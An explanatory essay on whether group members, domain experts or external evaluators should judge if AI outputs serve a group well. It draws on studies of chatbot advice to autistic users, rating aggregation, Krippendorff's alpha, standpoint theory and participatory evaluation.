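# Who should judge whether AI outputs serve a group well: members, domain experts or outside evaluators

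## What is being judged, and by whom

AI systems now produce text, images and advice tailored to particular groups, such as autistic workers, speakers of a dialect, a religious community or the inhabitants of a region. Three kinds of people could judge whether this output serves a group well: members of the group, domain experts with relevant training or professional experience, and external evaluators, who are independent of both the group and the developer. The choice of judge matters because the three often reach different verdicts, and developers use these verdicts to score AI systems and train new ones.

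For example, a worker who is drained after a long day might ask a chatbot whether to join his colleagues for drinks and get to know them, or decline and rest. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 120 versions of this dilemma through six large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), with and without a line disclosing that the user is autistic. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining in 74.4% of its replies with the disclosure and 15.5% without it. The other five models shifted the same way, and on average disclosure made the advice to decline about 2.4 times as likely. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may answer differently, but people can disagree about the advice whatever the exact rate.

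Wohn and colleagues showed 11 autistic adults examples of the models' advice, and the participants disagreed about its caution. One appreciated it because she did not want a chatbot pushing her into burnout. Another said, "It's not helping you be you." A job coach might worry instead about what a worker loses at the office by never turning up. Jang, Moharana and colleagues found in *It's the only thing I can trust* (2024) that coaches do sometimes doubt advice that autistic workers like. An outside auditor can set these opinions aside and measure how much the advice changes when only the disclosure changes. Wohn and colleagues divide the difference between the two rates by the larger one, which for Claude 3.5 Haiku gives (74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4, or 0.79. They also checked whether calling oneself introverted shifts the advice in the same way, to see if the model treats "autistic" as a synonym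 for "introverted". They concede that a gap is not necessarily a fault. A user who mentions autism presumably wants the answer to take it into account.

### Four meanings of serving a group well

Some of this disagreement arises because "serve a group well" can mean portraying the group accurately, pleasing its members, advancing their interests, or benefiting them without harming anyone else. An output can do some of these without doing the others.

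One question is whether an output describes the group accurately. Advice that presumes autistic people dislike parties, for example, relies on a claim that is true of some and false of others. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes two errors, drawn from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, that models make when prompted with a demographic identity. In misportrayal, the model reproduces what outsiders think of the group instead of what members say about themselves. In flattening, it portrays all the members as alike. Members seem the obvious people to catch misportrayal. Flattening is harder for one member to see because it concerns how much the whole group varies, so a researcher with survey data may be better placed to judge it.

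Accuracy is only part of what people judge. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), people evaluating images applied correctness to objects with a clear counterpart in the physical world, but they also looked for missing things that, to them, made a place what it is. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) argues that an inaccurate portrayal is an injustice only if it contributes to a hierarchy of status between groups or within one.

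Only members can say whether they like an output. What they like may also differ from what is accurate. A community could reasonably want pictures of its members at work even if a statistically faithful sample would show many of them out of work. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) introduces the term "preferred representation" for how a community wants to appear in images, and describes models that score images by that standard. For three disability communities, the scores tracked the communities' own ratings significantly better than widely used image metrics did.

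Members' interests are what is good for them, whether or not they approve of it when rating outputs. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) separates what a person prefers, what the person would prefer if informed and rational, and what is best for the person "objectively speaking", which includes health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. Preferences differ from interests when people choose in ignorance or from addiction. They also differ when people want little because they have learned to expect little, which philosophers call adaptive preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) still uses preferences, but as evidence of a person's values rather than as the target of alignment.

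On this meaning, domain experts seem well placed to judge a reply's consequences, but much less so to weigh the goods against each other. A coach who has followed many clients has seen what came of the declined invitations, unlike a member who rates a reply in a minute or two. But the list of goods includes both rest and friendship without specifying how much of one is worth how much of the other, and the coach's experience is much less help in deciding that.

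The advice about drinks barely affects anyone outside the group. But suppose a chatbot writes the history of a border dispute for people on one side of the border. The history could please those people, and even help them, while libelling their neighbours. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relationship among four parties (the AI system, the user, the developer and society) and counts a system as misaligned if it disproportionately favours the user at society's expense. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but sets a similar limit. Tone and format may follow the user's wishes, but factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm third parties may not. The paper also calls for independent auditing. An external evaluator seems like the right judge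 in the border case, because the group's members are a party to the dispute.

### The three judges

A *member rater*, or in-group rater, belongs to the group that the output is for or about. Anyone else who rates it is an *out-group rater*, however much they know about the group. Researchers usually let people classify themselves. Wohn and colleagues recruited adults who identified as autistic, with or without a diagnosis, and also gave them a short screening questionnaire. All 11 participants had a diagnosis.

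A *domain expert* has relevant training or professional experience and may or may not be a member of the group. In *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, Kahn and Kohli (2024) discuss domain experts alongside "experiential experts", who include both people living an experience and those close to them. The mother of an autistic worker is therefore an experiential expert, but she is a member only if she is autistic herself. The difference matters when parents and autistic adults want different things from a chatbot.

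An *external evaluator* is a person or organization that is independent of both the group and the developer and judges outputs by stated criteria. An auditing firm or a university team with a published test can fill this role.

People and organisations do not always fit into just one of these categories. An autistic clinician is both a member and a domain expert. An advocacy organisation may employ professionals, speak for members and publish criteria, but it is not independent of the group and may not represent all of it. A member whom the developer pays is still a member, but has a reason to go easy on the product. The study by Wohn and colleagues also spans the categories. It is an audit by stated criteria, but its first author is autistic, and the team consulted an autism self-advocacy committee before the interviews. It therefore helps to ask what each verdict is based on. The autistic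 clinician is speaking as a member when she says "this would exhaust me", but she is relying on her practice when she says that clients who follow such advice tend to become isolated. A colleague who is not autistic could make that second judgement too.

Kahn and Kohli suggest matching each judge to a question, using the design of an aeroplane as an example. Structural engineers decide whether the plane is strong enough, passengers decide whether it is comfortable, and neither should do the other's job. The analogy works because strength and comfort can be judged separately, since a sound plane can still have uncomfortable seats. Advice is harder to divide this way. Whether a reply is "too cautious" depends both on how the worker feels about it and on what happens to him afterwards, so it is not clear in advance who should judge it. Kahn and Kohli leave open who decides which judge should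 answer such a question.

### From a rating to a trained model

One opinion about one reply has little effect, but opinions matter more when a team collects many of them as data. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that this work is a form of measurement, in which a team defines a concept, builds an instrument for it, applies the instrument to items and should then check the results. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, followed all these steps to measure toxic language about eight groups, including Black, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people.

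The study started with 2,520 machine-written statements about the groups. Adding an invented conversation before and after many of them brought the total to 6,822. The raters were 828 people living in the United States, recruited through a paid online platform. Each post received six ratings, half from members of the group it concerned and half from outsiders. Raters scored how toxic the post would be *to the target group*, from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic). Members could draw on their own reactions, while outsiders had to estimate someone else's, which is known as perspective-taking.

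Aggregation turns several ratings into one label. Suvarna and colleagues counted any score above 3 as toxic, a cut-off they chose because it gave the highest agreement between raters, not because of a theory about how much toxicity is too much. Many teams take a majority vote and treat the result, which Harvey and colleagues call a "silver label", as the truth. Suppose ten people rate the advice about drinks and two of them are autistic. If those two find it patronising and the other eight see nothing wrong, the majority label is "fine", and a dataset that keeps only that label omits the objection. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) identifies majority voting as a main point at which the views of marginalised raters are lost.

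The *gold label* is the rating that a team treats as correct. It often comes from experts, though most of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed wanted expert raters but could not regularly afford them. Suvarna and colleagues used members' ratings, and their later measurements depend on that choice. They tested existing systems on 669 held-back posts, and OpenAI's moderation tool matched the members' labels 63.6% of the time. That figure measures agreement with members and would be different if outsiders had supplied the gold labels.

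Finally, Suvarna and colleagues used the labels for training. Before any further training, Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, matched the members' labels on 64.3% of the test posts. Training raised this to 72.3% with outsiders' labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of all raters, and 75.2% with members' labels. Suvarna and colleagues read this as a reason to prefer members' labels, but the evidence is thin. The lead over the majority vote is about two posts out of 669, and the test used members' labels as the correct answers, which favours a model trained on them. Outsiders' labels alone produced nearly three quarters of the improvement that members' labels did.

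Chatbot developers use much the same process, except that raters often pick the better of two replies, and training then makes the model more likely to produce replies like the ones they chose. The people who rated the sample therefore influence the advice that every later user gets.

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores outputs in place of a human rater, usually using written criteria. It belongs to no group, so when the task is to record human preferences, Harvey and colleagues count its labels as misaligned because of their source, even if each label looks sensible.

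### Measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha

Before relying on ratings, teams usually check whether the raters agree. The raw percentage of matching answers is a poor guide, because people who answer at random will also match some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case with two observers, Meg and Owen, and ten items. If the items were pieces of advice, a 1 could mean "patronising" and a 0 could mean "fine". Meg gives a 1 to items 2 and 9, and Owen gives a 1 to items 1, 2, 3 and 6. Every other mark is a 0.

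Meg and Owen differ on items 1, 3, 6 and 9, so Dₒ is 4/10, or 0.40. Dₑ is the probability that two marks drawn at random from all 20 differ. With 14 zeros and 6 ones, that is (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or roughly 0.095. Meg and Owen agree on six of the ten items, but this is hardly better than chance, because most marks are zeros and random marks would match 56% of the time.

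On a scale such as 1 to 5, Krippendorff's alpha can treat a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5. This choice changes the result. For one set of ratings by four observers, Krippendorff calculates an alpha of 0.743 if the numbers are treated only as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if the distances between them count.

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that researchers describe agreement with conventional labels such as "fair" and "substantial", although the thresholds for these labels are not universally accepted. Suvarna and colleagues report alpha values from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women, which they call moderate and comparable to earlier work on toxic language.

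A low alpha can mean that the raters were careless, that the question was vague, that the raters genuinely disagree, or that the item contains too little information for anyone to judge. These causes need different remedies, but the cause cannot be identified from alpha alone. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, although withholding pay does not fix a vague question.

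A better way to find out is to ask the same person again later. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic variation, and asking again helps to tell them apart because a careless rater will tend to contradict the earlier answer, while someone with a settled view will mostly repeat it. Only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of research on language technology report such a check, according to a count that Harvey and colleagues cite. If each person's answers are stable over time but people still disagree with each other, the team can clarify the instructions. Any disagreement that remains probably reflects a real difference of view.

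A high alpha can mislead, because raters who share a misconception will agree with one another. Eight outsiders who have never felt patronised in this way could be unanimous about the advice on drinks. An alpha computed over members and outsiders together cannot show whether members disagree with outsiders or among themselves. To find out, a team has to calculate alpha separately for each set of raters and then compare the two sets' labels.

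## The case for members as judges

Outside evaluators can all agree that an AI output serves a group well and still be wrong. There are two arguments for asking the group's members instead. Members know things other people miss, and they have a right to decide how AI systems portray and serve them, whether or not they know more than anyone else. People often treat these as one argument, but they have different consequences. If members matter only for what they know, a developer could in principle learn it from them and then stop consulting them, which it could not do if they have a right to decide.

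### The argument from knowledge

The philosophical version of this argument is standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and sociologists developed in the 1970s and 1980s from Marxist ideas about class. It combines a modest claim with a much bolder one.

In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) uses the term "situated knowledge thesis" for the claim that social position shapes what a person can know. She uses "position" to mean a place in a hierarchy, including the work people do, the power they have over each other and the concepts they have for describing their lives. An autistic employee knows how long it takes to recover from an evening in a loud bar, and the employer usually has no occasion to find out. But the job coach's position also shapes what the coach knows. This modest claim therefore implies that members have a different view, but not necessarily a better one.

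The bolder claim is that people in marginalised positions have an advantage on some questions. Wylie and Sismondo, in *Standpoint Theory*, call this the most controversial part of the theory. It goes back to Hegel, who thought the slave's life reveals more about the relation between master and slave than the master's does, and to Marx, who applied the idea to workers and capitalists. Hartsock (2020), in *The Feminist Standpoint*, a chapter first published in 1983, applied it to the division of labour between men and women. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, reconstruct her reasoning. The prevailing view was that men's and women's roles were natural. Women had reason to doubt this because they were penalised for stepping out of their roles, which suggested that people were enforcing those roles. Men had less reason to doubt an explanation that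 favoured them.

Wylie uses a detective novel to give a fuller account of where such an advantage could come from. In Barbara Neely's *Blanche on the Lam*, a Black domestic worker solves a murder in the rich white family that employs her. The family talk in front of her as if she were not there, so she hears things that others do not. She checks what she hears with other people in the Black community, who know a great deal about the town's white families. She has to read her employers quickly to make her living, while they have never had to read her. She also has no stake in the family's good opinion of itself. A novel is not evidence that real domestic workers have these advantages, but a researcher could look for each of them in a real case. An autistic worker who has spent years studying what colleagues expect may have similar practice in seeing a workplace from two sides.

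Harding (1993) argues in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* that outsiders cannot make up the difference just by being more careful. When several teams repeat an experiment, differences in their results let them correct for values that differ between teams, but not for values they all share. Likewise, comparing raters' judgments won't reveal values that all the raters share. Harding's remedy is to start research from marginalised lives. In an example she takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, caring for children, the old and the sick can look like natural female behaviour to men who never do it, but anyone who starts from the lives of the women who do it will ask why the work falls to them.

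Harding also limits what members contribute. She thinks that marginalised lives supply the problems and the research agenda, but that the solutions may lie elsewhere, for instance in the beliefs and decisions of people who make policy. An autistic rater may be the first to ask why a chatbot treats an evening with colleagues as a danger, but the explanation could lie in the training data. Harding's view therefore doesn't fully support giving members the final verdict.

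### Why the advantage takes work

Wylie argues that standpoint theory does not need the belief that oppressed people automatically know better. Critics often accuse its advocates of believing this, but she doubts that any of them ever did. She defines a standpoint as a critical understanding of how one's social position affects what one knows, not just the position itself, and people have to work for it. Hartsock likewise wrote of constructing a standpoint on the basis of women's lives. Tilton and Toole describe this work as collective, a struggle in which people in similar situations together identify what keeps them there and come to question explanations they had taken for granted.

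This requirement solves two problems for the theory. It explains how people with very different lives can share a standpoint, since they can build one together. It also allows for gaps in what oppressed people know. Wylie, following the philosopher Uma Narayan, points out that oppression often cuts people off from education, information and theoretical tools. Workers in a Mexican border factory know in detail how managers get more work out of them, but they may not know why the company moved the plant there from West Virginia, or what would make it leave for Indonesia.

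The requirement is inconvenient for AI evaluation because recruiters usually select member raters by social position alone. A survey platform can find people who tick "autistic", but the tick does not show whether they have ever discussed work and burnout with other autistic people. Someone who rates replies alone may have absorbed the same assumptions as everyone else. Read strictly, standpoint theory therefore supports panels that meet and argue more than it supports large samples of individual ratings.

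Position alone can still help. Wylie's example is the archaeology of gender, a field that grew largely because women asked neglected questions about women in the past. Nearly half of the people at its first conference, in 1989, denied any affiliation with feminism. Wylie thinks belonging to the first sizeable cohorts of women in a male-dominated discipline made some of them notice what it had left out.

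The argument also doesn't cover every group that developers tailor outputs to. It gives an advantage in judging questions about a social order only to people whom that order disadvantages. These include autistic workers and speakers of a stigmatised dialect, but not a country's dominant religious community, at least not because of its religion. Members of that community know their own practices better than strangers do, but Harding would expect them to be poor judges of how those practices affect everyone else, unless they had examined their own position critically.

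### Privacy in rural Togo

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government of Togo used machine learning and mobile phone metadata (records of how people use their phones) to decide who was eligible for cash payments. Kahn and Kohli describe how they and their colleagues, some of whom had trained the models, studied the privacy risks. Specialists in privacy and development had already written about their concerns over surveillance, consent and re-identification (matching records to people after the names have been removed). The team noticed that this literature lacked the views of people in rural Togo, whose data the programme used.

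Kahn's first interviews with them failed. When asked to imagine uses of phone data that someone should support or prevent, many people stared blankly and said they had little understanding of what phone data was. The team then used pictures and stories to explain what a phone records and what someone could infer from it, and asked people how they would feel if their data went to a spouse, their household, the village, the government or researchers. People then had much more to say. They worried about harm if those close to them saw sensitive information, a concern the specialists had not raised.

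This is good evidence for Harding's view that members raise questions others miss, but much weaker evidence that members are better judges of privacy overall. The specialists raised re-identification, which could hurt villagers too. Kahn and Kohli treat neither set of concerns as the right one. The interviews also cannot establish how common a worry is, and the researchers mentioned the spouse and the village in their question, which probably encouraged answers about them. Still, the specialists could have asked about spouses and neighbours too.

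The failed interviews are at least as instructive as the successful ones. A team that gave up after getting blank stares might have wrongly reported that villagers had no views on privacy. A developer that asks members to score "harmlessness" from 1 to 5 could make the same mistake.

### Who counts as an insider

Merton (1972), in *Insiders and Outsiders*, attacked what he called the Insider doctrine, the view that a group's members have unique or privileged access to certain knowledge about the group, which outsiders are incapable of getting. His main example was the call for a "black social science". Under the matching Outsider doctrine, detachment gives outsiders the better view.

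Merton objects to both because nobody belongs to just one group. Everyone has what he calls a status set, a combination of positions such as sex, age, religion and nationality. An autistic woman who manages a team is an insider to the worker's autism but an outsider to his low rank in the office. If she finds the advice about drinks too cautious, her view may come from her experience of autism or from her preference, as a manager, that people turn up. Merton concludes that any doctrine based on a single membership is unstable and inadequate, and that insiders and outsiders build social knowledge through exchange with each other.

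This is a serious problem for the view that only members can know, which most standpoint theorists do not hold. Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, argues that men can achieve feminist standpoints. Wylie leaves open which features of a person's position matter to a given problem, to be settled case by case.

That answers Merton in theory, but whoever recruits the raters still has to choose which features to match on. Suvarna and colleagues matched raters to posts on one feature. A recruiter could try to match on more, for example by looking for raters who are autistic, employed, under thirty and not managers. Each added condition leaves fewer people to ask, and those who remain will still disagree with one another.

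### Whoever is in the room

A recruiter who has settled who counts as a member still has to consider which members turn up. Táíwò's *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* begins with Helen, a freelance journalist who offered to hand over a story to him because she had no idea what it is like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a philosophy professor who did not grow up in the kind of poor neighbourhood Helen had in mind. If he had, he writes, he and Helen would probably not have been on the phone.

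Táíwò traces this to American immigration law, which from 1965 gave preference to skilled workers like his parents. By his figures, about 112,000 Nigerian Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. Americans who defer to the Nigerian in the room will nearly always be deferring to someone from the small, fortunate group. He calls the result "elite capture", in which a group's best-off people control its agenda and resources. He criticizes the habit of deference that people have drawn from standpoint theory, but does not dispute the theory's basic claims.

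AI developers also have difficulty recruiting a panel that represents the whole group. A member panel tends to consist of people with spare time, an internet connection and a language in common with the researchers. Wohn and colleagues, for example, interviewed only people with an autism diagnosis. An autistic adult who has been unable to get a diagnosis might need different advice, and interviewing another hundred diagnosed people would not reveal that need.

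Some philosophers defend deferring to members. Pearlman and Williams describe a non-binary person who objects to whimsical signs for gender-neutral toilets, such as mermaids and aliens. They hold that a listener who is not transgender or non-binary should normally accept the speaker's word that the signs are harmful, even if the speaker gives no reason. Tilton and Toole reply that a listener who defers stops inquiring. The listener will be right about these signs, but will be unable to defend the judgement to others or spot a similar slight in another setting. Tilton and Toole recommend giving members' testimony extra weight and trying to understand the reasons for it.

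Their objection applies fairly directly to rating. A developer that collects only scores from members is deferring to them. It can train a model on the scores, but its staff may never learn why some replies scored badly. Asking raters for a one-sentence explanation costs a little more and helps staff judge cases no member has seen.

Táíwò's alternative is to build institutions in which people who have been left out can find things out for themselves. His example is Flint, Michigan, where residents reported discoloured, alarming-smelling tap water within about a month of the city changing its water source. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, maintained that the water was safe. It later produced a report that put lead within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents recruited independent scientists, handed out sampling kits to their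 neighbours and proved the report wrong.

The Flint water crisis supports relying on both members and laboratories. Residents knew early on that something was wrong with their water, but they could not tell from its smell and colour how much lead it contained. For AI, this would mean giving a group access to the system and to people who can test it, so that members could check their suspicions instead of only reporting them.

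### The argument from authority

If outsiders can learn what members know, as Tilton believes, a developer might learn it and then stop asking them. According to the argument from authority, the developer must keep asking, because people are entitled to a say in what others do to them and say about them, whether or not they are right. The disability rights movement took up the slogan "nothing about us without us" in the 1990s, after a long history of doctors, charities and officials deciding what disabled people needed. The slogan is consistent with many of those professionals having real expertise. Similarly, a patient has good reason to listen to a knowledgeable surgeon but may still refuse an operation that the surgeon correctly thinks would help.

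This argument is strongest where there are no facts for an expert to judge, as when a community chooses how it wants to appear in pictures. It is weaker for factual claims, since a group's right to judge a claim does not make a false claim true, and weaker again where outsiders bear the consequences.

The idea that people should judge what serves them is harder to apply to a group than to a person. An autistic user can decide how cautious she wants her own chatbot to be. But if twelve autistic people set the default for every autistic user, they decide for many people who never chose them. Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asks whether it is ever valid to speak for other people, especially those less privileged than oneself. One of her cases is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. In 1988 a group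 of Native writers asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were making it harder for Native authors to be heard, and she agreed.

Alcoff does not conclude that people should speak only for themselves, because keeping silent can be a way of avoiding responsibility, and even people who speak only about themselves affect how others see their groups. She asks people who want to speak for others to examine why they want to, how their position affects what they say, whom they are accountable to and what effects their words are likely to have.

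These questions suggest that the people a member panel speaks for should be able to find out what it decided, object, and replace its members. A panel that doesn't meet these conditions has a weak claim to authority, however typical its members are. Doing without a panel doesn't avoid Alcoff's problem, because the developer then speaks for the group.

### Supplying ratings and setting the criteria

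If members have a right to decide, it matters how much control over the decision they actually get. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on federal urban programmes in the United States, complained that officials used the word "participation" for arrangements that gave citizens very different amounts of power. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she proposed a scale with eight rungs to distinguish them. The examples from AI evaluation in the right-hand column are not hers.

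| Rung | What citizens do | A possible equivalent in AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Govern the programme | The group runs the evaluation and decides on release |
| 7. Delegated power | Hold the deciding vote on some matters | The group can veto a feature meant for its members |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate and share decisions | Members and the developer agree on the criteria |
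| 5. Placation | Advise, while officials decide | The developer may ignore its member committee |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions | Members rate outputs |
| 3. Informing | Receive information | The developer publishes its test results |
| 2. Therapy | Sit through attempts to change their attitudes | The developer explains to members why their complaints are mistaken |
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names to the officials' plans | A member panel meets for publicity after the launch |

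Arnstein counted only the top three rungs as real power. She called informing, consultation and placation "tokenism", and the bottom two rungs "nonparticipation".

By this standard, supplying ratings is tokenism even when the researchers take the ratings seriously. Suvarna and colleagues treated members' ratings as the correct ones, but chose the groups, the question and the cut-off themselves. Members cannot use a score from 1 to 5 to report a harm that the question left out.

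People who set the criteria for judging AI outputs can add new ones. The Mozilla Foundation has published an account of two workshops where participants tried this with Zuzi, a chatbot from the organisation Kwanele South Africa. Zuzi explains legal rights to survivors of gender-based violence and directs them to services in an emergency. Each workshop was online and lasted two hours. In the first, participants worked through five scenarios about K, a fictional person looking for legal and social help. They suggested what K might ask and which answers would be most useful. Then something unexpected happened in each story, and they discussed what could go wrong. In the second workshop, participants invented their own characters and scenarios, tried them out on Zuzi and proposed ways to deal with the problems they found.

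The discussions produced criteria that a general test of helpfulness would probably omit. If the connection fails halfway through, a survivor may have to tell her story again, which could retraumatise her. Participants also worried that Zuzi gave inconsistent answers when users rephrased a question, and that people might expect emotional support that a chatbot cannot give. They said it would need to understand slang and misspellings in languages other than English. The organisers wanted objectives that Kwanele's technical team could keep checking once Zuzi was in use.

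Participants did much more than supply ratings, but this was probably not yet partnership. They helped to write the criteria, while Kwanele's staff led the discussion groups, and the account mentions no vote or veto over Zuzi's release. It also doesn't say how many of the "community members" were survivors. The organisers didn't compare the results with a list from experts, and an experienced social worker might well have thought of the dropped connection.

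Members with more power could also ask whether a chatbot should be doing the job at all. *Testing LLMs in a sandbox isn't responsible* (2025), from Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, includes this among the questions that community-driven evaluation should answer. A rater who must pick the better of two replies cannot say that a survivor needs a person instead. The paper acknowledges that such evaluations might not scale or generalise. Its examples, on voting information, journalism and legal analysis, are evaluations that domain experts designed and led, so they are better evidence for local expertise than for judgement by members. When the group runs everything, evaluators call it empowerment evaluation, and they have long disputed whether it still counts as evaluation.

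Each step up the ladder also gives members more work. Rating a reply takes a minute or two, while running an evaluation could take months, and a developer may expect people to do it unpaid for the good of their community. Tilton and Toole argue that deference adds to the burden. If only members can get the answer right, they have to supply every answer, and many belong to groups that are already overburdened. For survivors of violence, the work can also mean revisiting what happened to them. A fictional character like K may help, since participants can draw on their experience without recounting it.

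Developers can pay members, ideally through an independent funder so that the payment doesn't make them more lenient. Developers can also do more of the work themselves. Harding expects members of dominant groups to learn about marginalised people's histories, achievements and hopes before trying to collaborate with them. A developer could read what autistic people have already written about burnout and office life before asking twelve of them to explain it again. The panel could then spend its time on how cautious the advice should be.

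## The case for domain experts as judges

Some faults in AI outputs are invisible to the people who receive them. Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot for a week of dinners from the region where she grew up. She can tell better than most dietitians whether the dishes are authentic and whether she would enjoy them. But suddenly eating a lot more leafy greens can reduce the drug's effect, and if the chatbot doesn't mention this, she has no reason to suspect that a warning is missing.

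The case for domain experts rests on faults that group members may miss. A careful reader can often catch a factual error by looking it up, but people notice an omission only if they know what should be there. Effects that appear months later are even harder to judge, because someone who follows a piece of advice finds out what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. A professional can compare many clients, which is one reason a job coach may doubt advice that an autistic worker likes. This advantage depends on the professional learning how things turned out, and in some fields that rarely happens.

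### The criteria that experts write

If experts notice things that recipients miss, they should set different standards. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria from five dietitians, five maths teachers, ten lay users who had once had help from a dietitian or tutor, and five language models from 2024 or earlier. Each person worked on three requests in one field, while the models worked on the requests in both. The nutrition requests were about a breakfast cereal, a diet for someone with Crohn's disease, and weight loss. Participants wrote down what a good answer should contain after reading only the request, then revised their lists after reading three chatbots' answers.

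The dietitians wrote precise rules, such as recommending only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. Lay users asked for a full ingredient list, plain language, bullet points and affordable food. The models mostly restated the request. The table gives the average number of nutrition criteria on some of the subjects, before and after reading the answers.

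| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians | Lay users | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of a diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | 0, then 0 | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Health considerations | 1.8, then 1.2 | 2.2, then 1.2 | 2.0, then 1.8 |
| Follow-up questions for the user | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | 0, then 0 |
| Understandable wording | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Visual layout | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

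The safety row supports the case for experts. One answer about weight loss recommended diets that can be harmful, and a dietitian responded by adding a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling. The lay users read the same answers but wrote no criteria about diet safety. They cared about health, and wrote roughly as many criteria on it as the dietitians did, but they probably didn't know which diets to worry about.

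Szymanski and colleagues conclude that lay users pay more attention than experts to clarity and layout. That was true before participants had seen any answers, when the dietitians wrote no criteria on either subject. But after seeing answers, the dietitians wrote more than twice as many criteria about understandable wording as the lay users did. Experts evidently object to confusing text when they see it, although a dietitian may be a poor judge of what confuses a patient.

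These groups are small, and nobody tested whether the experts' criteria lead to better verdicts. Szymanski and colleagues also chose the lay users because they had consulted a dietitian, not because they had the condition in the request, so the lay users were not group members in the sense that matters here. Someone who has lived with Crohn's disease for years might well have written about safety.

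Reading the answers also led dietitians, lay users and models to write criteria about features the answers already had. For example, after one answer opened by calling the cereal a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to give their verdict right away. A model added a criterion about sugar content only after an answer had mentioned it. This is a problem for any judge, because outputs will tend to meet a standard taken from them. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any outputs, and come back to review the outputs if the budget allows.

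Experts may not have the time or patience for all the work a development team needs from them. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) draws on the twelve weeks its first author spent inside a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The experts, consultants from the university's teaching centre, got tired of repetitive tasks, struggled to write criteria because they knew little about AI, and worried about their knowledge ending up in training data. When the team ran short of expert examples, it used data augmentation, which enlarges a small dataset by adding altered or artificial examples. It also combined the experts' evaluations with the developers' own judgement and scores from an LLM judge. The consultants kept going partly because they trusted the university and wanted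 to shape a tool for their own community. A commercial developer can't count on that, so a claim that experts evaluated its product may mean that they saw only a small part of it.

### Professionals reviewing peer supporters

Peer supporters are trained, non-clinical volunteers who offer emotional support and have often had mental health problems themselves. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, Sim, Lee and Choo (2025) had 12 peer supporters in Singapore each chat for about half an hour with a distressed client played by GPT-4o. The software also suggested replies, which nine of the 12 used, mostly after rewording them. Six mental health professionals then each watched recordings of two chats.

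The professionals praised much of what they saw, including how supporters paraphrased the client's worries, but they also found faults the supporters hadn't mentioned. One supporter described trying to make the client feel "like they are in it together", while a counsellor thought the same chat resembled coaching. Another supporter may have mistaken the client's agreement for progress, when the client was perhaps only trying to please. In ten of the chats, the professionals thought the supporter gave the client too much to take in at once. Most seriously, one client spoke of wanting to "escape from all these", and the professionals were concerned that the supporter moved towards solutions without finding out what the client meant.

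A counsellor judged some of the AI's suggestions sounder than what the supporters actually wrote. Other suggestions offered solutions before acknowledging the client's feelings, and one risked dismissing a worry by calling it "part of growing". A supporter who is unsure what to say may not be able to tell the sound suggestions from the flawed ones.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the supporters, who had to reply in real time. They also watched their recordings afterwards, but the researchers asked them about their decisions and the software and didn't ask them to list faults. The client was also simulated, so nobody can check whether a missed cue would have led to harm.

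Sim and colleagues treat the professionals' verdicts as one perspective, not as the correct answer. When a supporter told the client, "I am just like you too", a professional thought this didn't fit the client's low mood, but sharing one's own experience is much of the point of peer support. They add that professional training draws heavily on Western psychology, whereas people in Singapore often express distress indirectly and may take quick, practical advice as a form of care. This is a good reply to complaints about style and pacing, but a much weaker one to the complaint about the client who wanted to escape, since a peer supporter has as much reason as a psychologist to want to know what the client meant.

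### Expertise from commitment

The experts discussed so far had professional qualifications, but researchers have also counted activists as experts. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem compared how "experts", who were feminist and anti-racist activists, and "amateurs", who were workers from a crowdsourcing platform, labelled tweets as hate speech or not. The amateurs applied the hate speech label more often. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better than those trained on the amateurs'.

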